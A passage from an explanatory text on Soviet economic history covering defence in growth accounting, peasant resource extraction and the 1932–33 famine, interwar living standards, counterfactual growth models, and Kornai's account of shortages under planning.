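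A deeper reply to Kuznets is that people want defence. They vote for it and pay for it, so it should count as consumption, just as parks and schools do. Kuznets admitted that he could not fault this in formal logic, but thought the same reasoning would count too many things as final products. People also want the steel in their cars, for example, so every steel ingot would qualify. He made an exception for major wars, during which he was willing to treat military success as a purpose equal to consumption. The reply is also weaker for a dictatorship, where households had no say in military spending.

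Whether growth includes defence makes a large difference to the Soviet figures just before the war. Defence rose from 6.2% of output in 1937 to 13.8% in 1940, according to Bergson's figures, which Rosefielde reproduces. Total output grew by about 22% over those three years at 1937 factor costs. Defence accounted for about half of that growth, according to a rough calculation that mixes two kinds of prices.

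### Measuring what people get

Another approach gives up on valuing everything the economy makes and asks how well people live. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine someone who must live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will survive. A simplified version of their formula is:

lifetime welfare = life expectancy × (value of being alive + log of average consumption + value of leisure − ½ × inequality)

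Consumption here includes what the government provides. Because consumption is measured in logarithms, a 10% rise matters equally at any level, and inequality is the variance of log consumption between people. They set the value of being alive, a constant, so that the remaining life of an average 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. They then calculate what fraction of American consumption, with American life expectancy, leisure and inequality, would be as good as life in the other country. For France in 2005 the answer was 92%, though French income per person was 67% of the American level, because the French lived longer, worked less and were more equal.

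The welfare formula does not include output. If two otherwise identical countries each produce 100 per person but one consumes 80 and the other 40, welfare in the second is half that in the first. Doubling output without raising consumption would add nothing to welfare, so Tugan-Baranovsky's coal-and-iron economy would show no progress however fast it grew. In the mid-2000s, Chinese income per person was 10.1% of the American level, but welfare was only 6.3%. Household and government consumption came to 66% of income in China and 90% in the United States, and that difference alone lowered China's welfare relative to its income by about 27%. Shorter lives in China accounted for much of the remaining gap between welfare and income.

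Jones and Klenow's welfare measure can be unfair to a country that is investing for later. They acknowledge that it understates China's future welfare, though they found that correcting for this made only a modest difference. Their main measure also gives less weight to early death in very poor countries, because it values each lost year at the local standard of living. A life expectancy of 50 in Malawi lowers measured welfare by less than one of 61 in richer South Africa. A famine among poor peasants would therefore count for relatively little, but for much more in their alternative version, which values lost years at the American standard of living.

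Jones and Klenow's formula also has Kuznets's problem. It adds government consumption to what households buy, and national accounts include the running costs of the armed forces in government consumption. For the Soviet Union in 1940, the formula would count rearmament as a rise in living standards unless someone first subtracted those costs.

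## How did the Soviet state take resources from the countryside for industry?

In the Soviet Union of the 1920s, the food that factory workers needed belonged to peasants. The revolution had broken up the great estates, and small family farms cultivated more than 98% of the sown land, according to *Primary Accumulation in the Soviet Transition* (Harrison, 1985). The state owned the banks, controlled foreign trade and produced three-quarters of industrial output, but it grew almost no food.

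The Bolsheviks had already tried taking grain by force during the civil war, and peasants responded by planting less. By 1921 the sown area was about 35% smaller than in 1916, and a famine that year killed some five million people (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024, *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*). Lenin then introduced the New Economic Policy (NEP), under which peasants paid a tax in kind and could sell the rest of their crop freely. Farm output had returned to its pre-war level by 1926. But peasants no longer had landlords to pay, so they kept more of their produce and ate better, leaving less grain for the towns and for export.

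### The scissors crisis

In 1922 peasants could get a good price for their grain. By the summer of 1923 farm prices had fallen substantially while the prices of factory goods had risen sharply. On a graph, the two lines looked like opening scissors. Peasants became reluctant to sell, which threatened the supply of food to the towns and raw materials to the factories.

*Strategies of Economic Development* describes a split in the Communist Party over industrial prices. Leon Trotsky's allies thought industry was recovering too slowly, and wanted high industrial prices and state subsidies to pay for new equipment. The majority blamed the managers of state industry for using their monopoly to charge more and produce less. The majority won, and from early 1924 the party tried to lower industrial prices and let farm prices rise.

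The gap between industrial and farm prices narrowed but did not close. For the same factory goods, a peasant had to give up 56% more produce in 1925/26 than in 1913, and still 28% more in 1928/29. Harrison attributes this to high costs in Soviet industry, not to a policy of squeezing peasants. Holding down industrial prices also led to shortages, because state investment was raising incomes faster than consumer industries could expand. Peasants who couldn't spend their money had no more reason to sell grain than they'd had when industrial prices were high.

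### Preobrazhensky's case and Bukharin's reply

The economist Evgeny Preobrazhensky, the leading theorist of Trotsky's group, thought peasants would have to pay for much of the country's industrialisation. In *The New Economics* (1926), he called the process "primitive socialist accumulation", after Marx's account of how early capitalists got their first capital by plundering peasants, craftsmen and colonies. He ruled out colonial plunder, but argued that state industry was too small and backward to finance its own re-equipment, and that relying on its profits alone would leave it weak for a dangerously long time.

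He listed several ways to draw on private incomes, including taxes, railway charges and printing money. The state's monopoly of foreign trade would also let it buy grain cheaply at home, sell it abroad for more and keep the difference. The most convenient method was to charge more for factory goods than they cost to make, because this needed no tax collectors.

The state could take more from peasants without raising prices. Suppose a plough costs 10 roubles to make and sells for 12. If new equipment cuts the cost to 6 and the state lowers the price to 10, the peasant pays less and the state's margin doubles from 2 roubles to 4. Preobrazhensky wanted the state to take more from small producers than capitalism had, but from incomes that industrialisation would raise.

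Nikolai Bukharin, by now the chief defender of NEP, replied that taking less from peasants at first would allow the state to take more later. Peasants with money would invest in their farms and buy factory goods, industry's sales would grow, and its total profit could rise even at lower prices. The economist Lev Shanin made a more extreme version of this argument. He calculated that if capital earned 15% a year in farming and 6% in industry, 100 roubles would grow in three years to 152 in farming but only 119 in industry, and concluded that the country should develop farming first. Bukharin thought Shanin would postpone heavy industry for too long.

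Bukharin's argument was weak where it treated peasants as necessary customers. His own *Observations of an Economist* (1928) described Soviet crises as the reverse of capitalist ones, with demand running ahead of supply. Preobrazhensky saw that the state could keep buying steel and machinery whatever peasants bought. He could also point out that Shanin's calculations assumed the country had time to wait, and that the state would eventually have to collect what the farms had earned.

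Bukharin's argument was stronger when he treated peasants as suppliers. Industry needed their grain, cotton, flax and hides, and exports of their produce paid for foreign machines. As long as peasants controlled the land and the crop, they could refuse to sell on bad terms. Preobrazhensky had no good answer to this. In his introduction to the English edition of Preobrazhensky's book, the economic historian Alec Nove observes that Trotsky's group wanted prices that peasants would resent but did not face up to the coercion needed to impose them.

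### From requisition to collective farms

Peasants held back grain in the late 1920s, although their terms of trade were improving. Harrison blames both the empty shops and the state's pricing of farm produce. State agencies dominated the grain market and pushed the price down, but they had less control over meat, dairy produce and vegetables, so farmers switched to those. The government could have invested less, but Stalin ruled that out. It could also have let the prices of factory goods rise until shops stayed stocked, but that would have openly cut living standards. Instead, in early 1928, Stalin used the police to requisition grain. Bukharin called the policy "military-feudal exploitation" and lost his leading posts the following year.

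Forced collectivisation began in late 1929. Officials made peasants pool their land and animals in large collective farms. They also exiled about two million people, whom they labelled *kulaks*, or rich peasants, to Siberia and other remote regions. By the summer of 1932 more than 60% of rural households lived on collective farms. Many peasants slaughtered or neglected the animals they were losing. Markevich and colleagues report that the number of horses fell by 42% and cattle by 40% between 1929 and 1932. The country lost much of its ploughing power and manure, along with the animals villagers would normally have eaten after a bad harvest.

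Preobrazhensky had favoured collective farming in principle but had not proposed imposing it by force. At the party congress of 1934, where former oppositionists recanted, he said he had failed to foresee collectivisation and praised Stalin's "remarkable far-sightedness". Nove suspects he was really telling the delegates that Stalin had carried out Preobrazhensky's own programme by more ruthless means. Stalin had him shot in 1937.

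Collectivisation took away the peasants' power to refuse to sell. State procurement, the compulsory delivery of produce at prices the state set, accounted for 96% of farmers' sales by 1932. Harrison uses the work of the Soviet economist A. A. Barsov to tabulate what happened to prices.

| Price in 1932 (1928 = 100) | |
|---|---|
| Farm produce under the state's procurement plan | 109 |
| Factory goods in state and co-operative shops | 292 |
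| Factory goods on the free market | 674 |
| Food on the free market | 3,006 |

So even when state shops had goods, the payment for a sack of grain delivered under the plan bought only about 37% as much there as it had in 1928.

The state used grain from the countryside to feed the towns and build up reserves. It also exported some to pay for machinery, even though world grain prices were low.

The government raised money from low procurement prices through the turnover tax. Suppose the state pays a farm 10 roubles for a quantity of grain, spends 20 on milling, baking and transport, and sells the bread for 100. The remaining 70 roubles are turnover tax. The worker who buys the bread pays the tax in its price, but the farm also bears part of the burden if a free buyer would have offered 40 roubles for the grain. The government's accounts do not show how the burden divides between them.

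Industry also drew workers from the countryside. Between 1928 and 1932 the public sector doubled its workforce, adding more than 11 million jobs, mostly in large-scale industry and construction. By 1940 it had added about 20 million. Most new industrial recruits were peasants, typically young and with no factory experience. Many chose to leave the village because towns offered more reliable supplies and better prospects. The state arrested or deported others and sent them to building sites as forced labourers.

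### The famine of 1932–33

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 5 million to 10.8 million. Between 2.6 million and 3.9 million people died in Ukraine, and 1 million to 1.5 million died in Kazakhstan, most of them Kazakhs.

Harvests had fallen, and the state kept taking a large share of the smaller crop. Markevich and colleagues reconstructed Ukraine's grain harvests from secret reports Gosplan had prepared for senior officials, because the published figures were inflated.

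| Year | Ukrainian harvest, million tonnes | State procurement, million tonnes | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

After the poor harvest of 1931, the government heard reports of starvation but did not reduce procurement. Some hungry peasants ate their seed grain, which helped make the next harvest smaller. Procurement from the 1932 harvest left rural Ukraine with about 0.5 kg of grain per person per day, against an estimated need of 0.78 kg. Without procurement, it would have had 1.01 kg. If Ukraine had also fed its own towns, its whole population would have had 0.79 kg per person, just above the estimated need. The other Soviet republics produced enough to feed themselves.

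Allen reaches a similar conclusion for the whole country, arguing that people starved because of how the state distributed food. He estimates that the Soviet food supply provided 2,022 calories per person per day in 1932, almost the same as the 2,030 of 1929, when there was no famine.

In January 1933, as deaths approached their peak, Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving. The aid Ukraine had received in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day.

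Historians disagree about why so many of the famine's dead were Ukrainian. Robert Conquest argued that Stalin's government deliberately used the famine to terrorize Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft attributed the high mortality to bad weather and heavy procurement from a productive region, not to any particular hostility toward Ukrainians. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine.

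Markevich and colleagues tested these explanations with data from 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. A simplified version of their equation is:

deaths per 1,000 = province's usual level + year's usual level + *b* × Ukrainian share × famine + *g* × grain per head × famine

"Famine" equals 1 for the famine year and 0 otherwise, and each death rate is matched with the previous year's harvest. If Ukrainians died at higher rates only because their provinces grew too little grain, *b* should be zero and *g* negative. Instead, *b* was 51, meaning that an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than an equally urban province with the same expected harvest and no Ukrainians. The usual death rate was about 21 per 1,000. Provinces that grew more grain did not have fewer famine deaths.

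The same pattern appeared among Ukrainians living in Russia and Belarus, and between districts of the same province. It did not appear in the famine of 1892, under the tsars, so a long-standing feature of Ukrainian farming or village life is an unlikely cause. The state also took a larger share of the harvest where more Ukrainians lived, with a difference of 18 percentage points between a wholly Ukrainian province and one without Ukrainians.

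From these estimates, the three economists calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine and 77% lower across the three republics. They trace about half of the difference to grain procurement. Other policies, such as travel restrictions and the seizure of other foods, may account for the rest.

The percentages are less certain than the pattern. No records give deaths by ethnicity, so the study's estimates rely on where people lived. Its model also accounts for only 1.5 million famine deaths in Ukraine, well below the usual estimates. Because the equation compares provinces within each year, it cannot rule out that the general fall in the harvest also caused deaths. The evidence for discrimination in procurement is strong, but it does not establish that the government intended mass death from the start.

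### Did farming pay for industry?

In the late 1960s Barsov tested the assumption, held by most Western economists for decades, that Stalin had financed industry by taking resources from the peasants, much as Preobrazhensky had recommended. He compared what agriculture sold to the towns with what it received in return. At 1928 prices, its sales were worth 3.2 billion roubles in both 1928 and 1932, while its purchases rose from 4.0 billion to 4.7 billion. On this measure industry was subsidising agriculture, and by more in 1932 than before collectivisation.

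The American economist James Millar concluded that collectivisation had given industry no additional resources. Peasants sold what food they had left to hungry townspeople on the free market, where prices rose so much that the average price farmers received tripled between 1928 and 1932, despite low procurement prices. The average price they paid for industrial goods rose 2.4-fold, so their terms of trade improved by about 30%. Industry also had to send tractors to the countryside to replace horses that had died.

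However, 1928 prices may undervalue farm produce, because farm prices were still low relative to industrial prices that year. Barsov therefore made a second calculation based on the labour needed to produce each sector's goods. By this measure, agriculture gave more than it received throughout the period. Its net contribution rose temporarily but was about the same in 1932 as in 1928, and it fell from 54% of industrial investment to 18% as investment grew. The burden was very uneven. In 1931 collective farms gave up goods worth almost eight times what they received, while state-owned farms received more than they gave.

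Michael Ellman, working from Barsov's figures, attributed 30% of the increase in investment to the growth of the industrial workforce. Lower wage costs per unit of output, mainly from falling real wages, covered the other 70% and also offset a decline in agriculture's contribution. On this account, industrial workers paid for the investment drive, though many of them had been peasants a few years earlier.

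Allen accepts that agriculture's terms of trade improved but gives four reasons for still regarding the sector as a source of industry's savings. The state spent the turnover tax on investment. Without that tax, the terms of trade would have improved even more. If farm produce is valued at what consumers paid for it, minus processing costs, agriculture becomes a large net saver. His simulations also show that an investment boom lowered peasants' incomes under collectivisation but not under NEP.

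The simulations estimate how peasants would have lived under a different policy, which is the most important question. Barsov's accounts cannot be used to answer it, because they compare peasants with their own position in 1928, and a boom in the towns would have made food more valuable anyway. But the simulations depend on assumptions about how an NEP economy would have worked, and Allen himself doubts that collectivisation raised growth by much.

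Harrison considers the movement of labour more important than that of produce. Agriculture's contribution in goods barely grew, while millions of people left households and private work for public construction sites and factories at lower real wages. He thinks this resembled a plan to conscript peasants for public works, which Bukharin had supported in 1920 before changing his mind.

Workers who move to the city still need food from the countryside. A village of 100 people might grow 100 sacks of grain, eat 90 and sell 10. If 20 people whose work isn't needed leave for the city, the harvest stays the same and the remaining 80 eat 72 sacks. The village can now supply 28 sacks, enough to feed the 20 migrants and still provide the original 10, without anyone eating less. But the villagers may prefer to eat the extra 18 sacks themselves, or want cloth in exchange. Compulsory procurement let the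 state take the grain without supplying the cloth. Ellman therefore argued that collectivisation helped industry by securing both workers and their food. Millar thought industry could have had both without collectivisation, and that procurement only limited the damage collectivisation had done.

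## Did Soviet households get poorer while industry grew?

Soviet output per person was about 60% higher in 1937 than in 1928, according to *The Soviet economy* (Davies, Harrison and colleagues, 2018). Almost all of the growth came after 1932. Economists have argued for decades about whether household consumption grew as well.

The American economists Abram Bergson and Janet Chapman estimated in the early 1960s that consumption per head and industrial workers' real wages both fell during Soviet industrialisation (summarised in Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, *New Russian Economic History*, 2024). Consumption did not regain its 1928 level until around 1950.

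The standard method in this early work was to divide household spending by a price index. The result depends heavily on the index. If spending per head rises sixfold, consumption falls by 14% if prices rose sevenfold, but rises by 20% if they rose fivefold. Soviet families paid one price for food in state shops and a much higher one at peasant markets, so the right index was far from obvious.

Allen (1998) concluded in *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928–1940* that consumption per head rose 27% from 1928 to 1937. He added up the output of farm produce and factory goods instead of adjusting household spending for price changes. This method still has the index-number problem, but it avoids having to work out what each family paid.

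Allen agrees with Bergson and Chapman that real wages fell in most urban and industrial jobs. Average consumption can still rise if enough people move from poorer places to richer ones. Suppose 80 villagers consume 100 each and 20 townspeople consume 200 each, so the average is 120. Then 15 villagers move to town, where consumption falls to 180 each, while village consumption stays at 100. The average rises to 128 because the migrants consume 80% more than before, even though no one else consumes more.

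A family's consumption can also rise while wages fall if more of its members take jobs. A family of four has 25 per person when it lives on one wage of 100, and 35 per person when it lives on two wages of 70, though the second earner then has less time for anything else.

In Allen's account, most of the gain went to people who moved from the countryside to the towns. Smaller gains went to workers promoted to better jobs, to the record-breaking workers known as Stakhanovites, and to employees in administration, health and education. His 27% gain is therefore compatible with a fall in living standards for workers who stayed in the same factory job.

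### What people ate

Allen's method also has a weakness. It estimates how much food people ate by subtracting seed, animal feed, exports and losses from the harvest, so an error in the harvest figure becomes a proportionally larger error in food. Suppose the recorded harvest is 100, the true harvest is 90, and the other uses take 40. The estimate for food is then 60 when the true figure is 50, so an 11% error in the harvest becomes a 20% error in food. Davies and colleagues found that the Soviet government did not report the harvest honestly to the public in any year of the 1930s, and that in 1939 it inflated the 1937 figure still further. They reject Allen's estimate and use surveys of what households ate instead.

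The Soviet statistical agency ran these surveys throughout the Stalin years but kept the results in its archives. The historian Julie Hessler compiled many of them for *Appendix D. Household budget data and consumption trends*, and trusts them more than estimates built on theoretical models. But she notes that families wrote down their purchases after the fact, and that statisticians ignored many of the urban poor, including servants, cab drivers and self-employed craftsmen. Her table *Workers' annual per capita food consumption, in kg per year* includes these figures.

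| Workers' food per person per year | 1928 | 1933 | 1937 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and other cereals (kg) | 171 | 192 | 251 | 248 |
| Potatoes (kg) | 94 | 76 | 83 | 55 |
| Meat and fish (kg) | 62 | 16 | 27 | 22 |
| Milk and dairy produce (litres) | 74 | 19 | 36 | 32 |
| Eggs (number) | 89 | 4 | 20 | 32 |

In 1937 workers ate almost 50% more bread than in 1928, but less than half as much meat, fish and milk. Such a change can make a diet much worse even if it doesn't reduce calories. The 1937 harvest was also unusually good, so comparisons that end in that year make the decade look better than it was.

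The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the 1928 figures come from a different archive file. In *Peasants' annual per capita food consumption, in kg per year*, which draws on the same file, peasants appear to eat twice as much meat and fish in 1928 as in 1924, but 40% less grain. This more likely reflects a change in how officials ran the survey than a change in diet. Comparing 1924 with 1940 avoids that file and shows peasants eating 7% more grain and 30% less meat and fish, although another estimate puts their 1940 grain consumption at 195 kg instead of 276.

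Allen's migrants should be compared with the villagers they used to be, and these tables allow a rough comparison. A worker in 1937 ate about as much grain and meat as a peasant in 1924, half as many potatoes, and about a quarter as much milk. This suggests that any gains migrants made were mostly not in food.

Allen's calorie estimates are more favourable. He puts the food supply at 2,900 calories per person per day in the late 1930s, which is 16% above his figure of 2,500 for the late 1920s but 43% above his figure for 1929 alone, so the size of the improvement depends on the starting year. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that the historian Stephen Wheatcroft used household surveys and found that calorie intake fell somewhat between the wars. Another historian, Sergei Nefedov, used the same surveys and found a 20% fall for the farm population between the mid-1920s and 1937.

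Workers also spent a larger share of their money on food: 43.8% in 1927, 59% in 1933 and 55.3% in 1937, according to *Working-class budgets*. This share usually rises when families become poorer, but it can also rise when food prices outpace other prices or when shops have few clothes to sell. Workers' cloth purchases fell from 11.1 metres per person in 1927 to 4.7 in 1933, then rose to 8.7 in 1939, according to *Workers' annual per capita cloth, clothing, and shoe consumption*. They bought more pairs of shoes in 1939 than in 1927, but fewer leather ones and more made of rubber and felt.

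Buying goods took time as well as money. The government began rationing food in the towns in 1928–29 and ended it in the mid-1930s, but shortages and queues continued. Davies and colleagues take the rise in households' unspent cash and in peasant market prices in the late 1930s as a sign that goods were becoming scarcer in the state shops. Both would also rise if incomes simply grew faster than the supply of goods, so they are good evidence of forced saving but weaker evidence that people were consuming less.

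Zhuravskaya and colleagues conclude that living standards between the wars showed "at best modest growth, on average". That seems fair, since the food surveys make it hard to believe that established workers lived better in 1937 than in 1928, and even Allen limits the gains to people who lived in the towns or moved there.

### Heights, deaths and housing

Physical measures of living standards avoid the problem of prices. *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2008) collects measurements of children's heights, which depend on food, illness and hard work while a child is growing. Ten-year-old boys in Moscow averaged 128 cm if born in 1915 and 132 cm if born in 1929. In Moscow and Kharkov, boys born in the late 1930s were about as tall as those born ten or twenty years earlier. Brainerd concludes that children's health improved in the 1920s and stagnated during industrialisation.

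The timing is less clear, because a boy born in 1929 did most of his growing in the 1930s, while a boy born in 1938 spent much of his childhood in wartime. Only three cities have data covering these years, and Brainerd does not regard the result as definitive. The surveys also tended to miss the worst-off children, because researchers sometimes excluded those who looked ill or underfed. Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable. In most of the eight regions where Brainerd could make them, boys born during the famine of 1932–33 or the year after it were noticeably shorter for their age.

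Adult heights are even harder to link to living conditions in a particular period. *Debate on the Population Well-Being and the Russian Revolution* cites average heights of 167.4 cm for men born in 1926–30 and 169.5 cm for men born in 1941–45. Soviet families were unlikely to have lived better during the German invasion than in the 1920s, so adult height does not reliably show conditions in the year of birth.

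Heights can also stagnate while people buy more, as happened in England and the United States during early industrialisation, when crowding and pollution damaged health. Conversely, clinics and vaccination can lower death rates even when families have less to spend. According to figures Allen uses, Soviet life expectancy rose by three years for men and five for women during the 1930s, which he attributes to better food as well as medical services. These figures compare only the start and end of the decade, so they leave out the famine years in between.

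Housing was already cramped before industrialisation. Townspeople averaged less than six square metres each in 1926, below the official health minimum of eight. *Workers' lodgings, 1923-1938* shows how workers' families lived.

| Share of workers' families (%) | 1927 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate house or flat | 37 | 37 |
| Part of a flat | 11 | – |
| One room | 41 | 40 |
| Part of a room | 12 | 10 |
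| Dormitory | – | 13 |

The better-housed families kept their position, but the share living in part of a room or in a dormitory rose from 12% to 22%. The figures do not show how many people shared each room. For a migrant, the relevant comparison would be with the village house he had left.

### Allen's simulations

These measures don't show what households would have had under a different policy. Allen tried to estimate this with a two-sector model of about fifty equations, based on Feldman's. He varied the share of producer goods used to make more producer goods, whether farms were collectivised, and whether factories had to make a profit.

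In the version with "hard budgets", a factory hires workers only until the last one adds as much output as he costs in wages. With "soft budgets", the state covers losses and sets output targets, so factories hire more. Suppose a worker's wage is 100 and he would add 60 to a factory's output. A firm that needs a profit will not hire him. But if he adds nothing on his family's overcrowded farm, the country gains 60 when a loss-making factory hires him.

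The table shows the model's results for 1939 GDP in billions of 1937 roubles. Actual GDP was 200.9 in 1928 and 344.9 in 1939.

| Share of producer goods reinvested in the sector | Private farms, hard budgets | Private farms, soft budgets | Collective farms, soft budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (as in the 1920s) | 240.6 | 284.8 | 270.1 |
| 12% | 252.8 | 303.6 | 293.5 |
| 17% | 268.6 | 324.0 | 321.6 |
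| 23% (as in the mid-1930s) | 290.3 | 348.3 | 364.6 |

With 1920s-style investment and hard budgets, GDP reaches 240.6, which means no growth per person. Giving priority to heavy industry raises it by 21%, to 290.3. Soft budgets add 20%, taking it to 348.3, and collectivisation adds 5%, taking it to 364.6. Allen concludes that heavy industry and soft budgets explain Soviet growth, and that collectivisation contributed little. At the three lower investment rates, collectivisation reduces output. It raises output in the last row because it drove people into the towns faster and farm output had recovered by the late 1930s, but even there it lowers consumption per head.

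The version of the model without collectivisation comes closer to actual GDP than the version with it, which overshoots by about 6%. A model that roughly reproduces actual events can still be wrong about the alternatives. The benefit of soft budgets in particular depends on how little the extra workers would have produced in the villages.

### Stalin, the tsars and Japan

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, took a different approach. They began with a model of a perfectly working market economy with two sectors, farming and everything else. In such an economy people move between sectors until one more worker adds equal value in each. Real economies depart from this, and the authors call the size of each departure a "wedge". A simplified version of their labour wedge is:

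labour wedge = value added by one more worker outside farming ÷ value added by one more worker in farming

A wedge of 1 means that moving people between sectors would gain nothing. In Russia between 1885 and 1913 the wedge averaged about 6, which means that far too many people were working on the land. Peasants who wanted to leave often needed their commune's consent and could not sell their land, and industrial cartels held down output and hiring. Similar wedges measure whether capital was in the wrong sector and whether the country invested too little. Together with each sector's productivity, the wedges reproduce the historical data exactly. The economists could then replace them with the wedges of another period or country and recalculate.

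Under Stalin, most of the barriers eventually fell below their tsarist level, which helped growth. But total factor productivity dropped by about a fifth in farming between 1928 and 1932, and by about a third in the rest of the economy by 1933. Collectivisation had disrupted farming, while industry struggled with inexperienced recruits and had to replace lost horses with tractors, which took half of the country's high-quality steel in 1932.

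Compared with a Russia in which the tsarist wedges and productivity trends had continued, people lost the equivalent of 24% of their consumption in 1928–40. Stalin's policies account for only about 10 percentage points of that loss. The other 14 come from the low capital stock of 1928, a legacy of war and revolution. The generation born in 1940 gains 16.5% over a lifetime because it inherits an economy with lower barriers. For a model household that starts in 1928 and lives for ever, later gains offset most of the early losses, and the net loss is 1%.

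The later gain assumes that the Second World War never happened, and it varies with the productivity growth assumed after 1940. The calculation also assigns everyone the average consumption, so it doesn't reflect that some people starved while others were promoted. Cheremukhin and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on the losses, even before counting political repression.

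The paper also models two other paths. Japan had about the same income per head as Russia before the First World War and similar wedges, but its industrial productivity grew faster between the wars. On Japan's path, a Russian born in 1928 would have been about 31% better off than under Stalin. If the New Economic Policy had continued with tsarist productivity growth, the result would have been close to what happened under Stalin. With Japanese productivity growth, it would have been 20% better.

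Although their conclusions seem to differ, Allen and Cheremukhin's group both find that Soviet growth came mainly from moving workers and capital out of farming, and neither finds that it required collectivisation. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe later work in which Cheremukhin's group traced most of the fall in barriers to the end of monopoly power in industry. This is close to Allen's point about soft budgets, since output targets made factories expand where a cartel would have restricted production to keep prices up.

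They disagree about what Russia would have become without the Bolsheviks. Allen thinks Japan was a unique success, built on reforms that went beyond anything the tsars imagined. Much of Russia's growth before 1914 depended on rising wheat prices, which later collapsed, so he thinks a capitalist Russia would have looked more like Latin America or India. If he is right, the tsarist trend sets too high a standard for judging Stalin. A 2021 study by Korolev gives Allen some support. It forecasts Russia's path without the revolution from its earlier relationship to other economies. Russia grows steadily through the 1920s in these forecasts, but in most versions it is poorer in the 1930s than the Soviet Union actually was. The forecasts for the 1930s vary considerably with the method.

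## Did consumers in planned economies have any say over production?

In peacetime, except in the years of rationing, Soviet households could usually decide how to spend their money. A worker could put 100 roubles towards bread, vodka or a winter coat, depending on what the shop had. This freedom to choose falls short of consumer sovereignty, which also requires that buyers' choices decide what factories make next.

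Suppose a shop receives 100 pairs of brown shoes and 100 pairs of black, but its customers want 150 brown pairs and 50 black. If the manager could charge more for brown and less for black, every pair would sell and every customer would have chosen freely. In a market economy, brown shoes would be more profitable, so shoemakers would make more of them. A Soviet factory whose plan called for 100 pairs of each would make the same number next year unless an official changed the plan.

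### How planners set targets

According to *Dynamics of National Income, Investment, and Consumption in the Socialist Economy* (Feiwel, 1970), Soviet leaders began with two political decisions: how much of national income to invest and which industries should get the investment. How much households wanted to save had almost no effect on either decision.

Gosplan then drew up a balance for each important material, comparing the expected supply with what users needed. Suppose the country expected to have 100 tonnes of steel, but industries asked for 110, including 20 for refrigerators and bicycles. Planners could order the steelworks to produce more, but that would take more coal and ore, which would upset other balances. It was easier to give the refrigerator and bicycle makers 10 tonnes instead of 20. Planners rarely had time for many rounds of corrections, so they usually started from the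 previous year's output and added a few per cent. Ministries divided the totals into targets for individual factories.

Soviet officials decided both how much people consumed in total and which goods they consumed, often in minute detail. They treated consumption as a constraint on industrialisation, because it had to stay high enough for the population to endure. Feiwel imagined a milder system in which planners would fix total consumption but shoppers would decide which goods made it up.

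Official doctrine also required producer goods to grow faster than consumer goods. The share of consumer goods in Soviet industrial output fell from 60.5% in 1928 to 42% in 1938 and 28.4% in 1958. The Soviet economist Stanislav Strumilin pointed out that another thirty years of the same decline would take the share below zero. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki showed that the doctrine wasn't necessary for growth, because national income can grow at a steady rate when investment grows only as fast as income.

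### Kornai's shortage economy

A low priority for consumer goods explains why Soviet factories made few of them, but not why shops ran out. A very poor country can have full shops if its people have little money. The most influential explanation for the shortages came from János Kornai, an economist who lived and worked in communist Hungary. Friedrich Hayek had argued in the 1930s that planners could never gather all the knowledge they needed. Kornai emphasised that planners couldn't provide the right incentives (Skidelsky 2007, *Winning a Gamble with Communism*).

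Kornai began by distinguishing hard budgets from soft ones, a distinction Allen later built into his simulations. Under Kornai's "soft budget constraint", the managers of a loss-making firm expect the state to rescue it with a subsidy, a tax cut or a loan that nobody expects it to repay.

Such a rescue changes how the firm buys. Suppose a factory spends 60 on steel and sells its products for 100. If the price of steel doubles, a firm with a hard budget has to use less steel, charge more or shut down. A firm with a soft budget can order as much as before and ask the ministry for the missing money. In *Resource constrained versus demand constrained systems* (1979), Kornai concluded that such a firm's demand becomes almost insatiable.

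Unreliable deliveries make this worse. A manager who needs 100 tonnes of steel and usually receives 80% of what he orders will ask for 125 and keep any surplus in case the next delivery fails. When every manager does this, deliveries become even less reliable.

The same managers want to expand because a larger factory brings them more status and influence, and they lose little if the investment turns out badly. Ministries want their industries to grow for similar reasons. Kornai called this "investment hunger". Planners can refuse some projects, but those they approve still tend to need more labour and materials than are available. Kornai compared the economy to a system of water tanks in which the water is slack and firms keep pumping out whatever remains.

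Households can't compete with firms for goods on equal terms, because nobody rescues a family that overspends. The shops that supply households compete with factories and building sites for the same cloth, paint and lorries. Firms may also buy up finished consumer goods, a practice economists call siphoning. Kim (2000), in *Causes of repressed inflation in the Soviet consumer market*, found that Soviet enterprises' unauthorised demand for consumer goods tended to grow between 1965 and 1989.

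In Allen's simulations, soft budgets raised Soviet output in the 1930s because factories hired people who had little to do on the farm. In Kornai's account, firms keep absorbing labour and materials until they run into bottlenecks, so weak demand does not stall a planned economy. Kornai contrasted this with capitalism, where demand usually limits production and firms have to look for customers.

### A pair of shoes and a car

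A woman in Budapest who wanted brown leather shoes in size 37 might find only size 40 in the first shop. She could try other shops, join a queue outside one that was expecting a delivery, or come back the next month. She could also buy black shoes in size 38 and wear thick socks. Kornai called this last choice forced substitution. The sales figures would record it as an ordinary sale, without showing that she had wanted a different pair.

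Soviet car buyers had to put their names on a list and often waited a decade for a Lada, according to The Moscow Times' *Ladas Out but the Waiting List Is Still Long*. Hungary obtained the same cars, known there as Zhigulis, partly in exchange for Ikarus buses and Globus tinned food. Hungary had a weak bargaining position, and a Zhiguli at first cost 80,000 forints, several years' average pay, according to MaNDA's *Cars in the socialist bloc*. A longer waiting list didn't get Hungarian buyers a better deal or oblige the Soviet Union to build more cars.

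Consumers could skip the queue for a new car by buying a used one from a private seller. In East Germany, used cars often cost more than new ones because buyers were also paying to avoid the wait.

### Were prices simply too low?

Used car prices suggest a simpler explanation of shortage, which is that shoppers queued because governments refused to charge as much as buyers would pay. Suppose the state has 100 cars to sell at 5,000 each and 300 people want one at that price. If only 100 people would pay 9,000, charging that much would end the queue.

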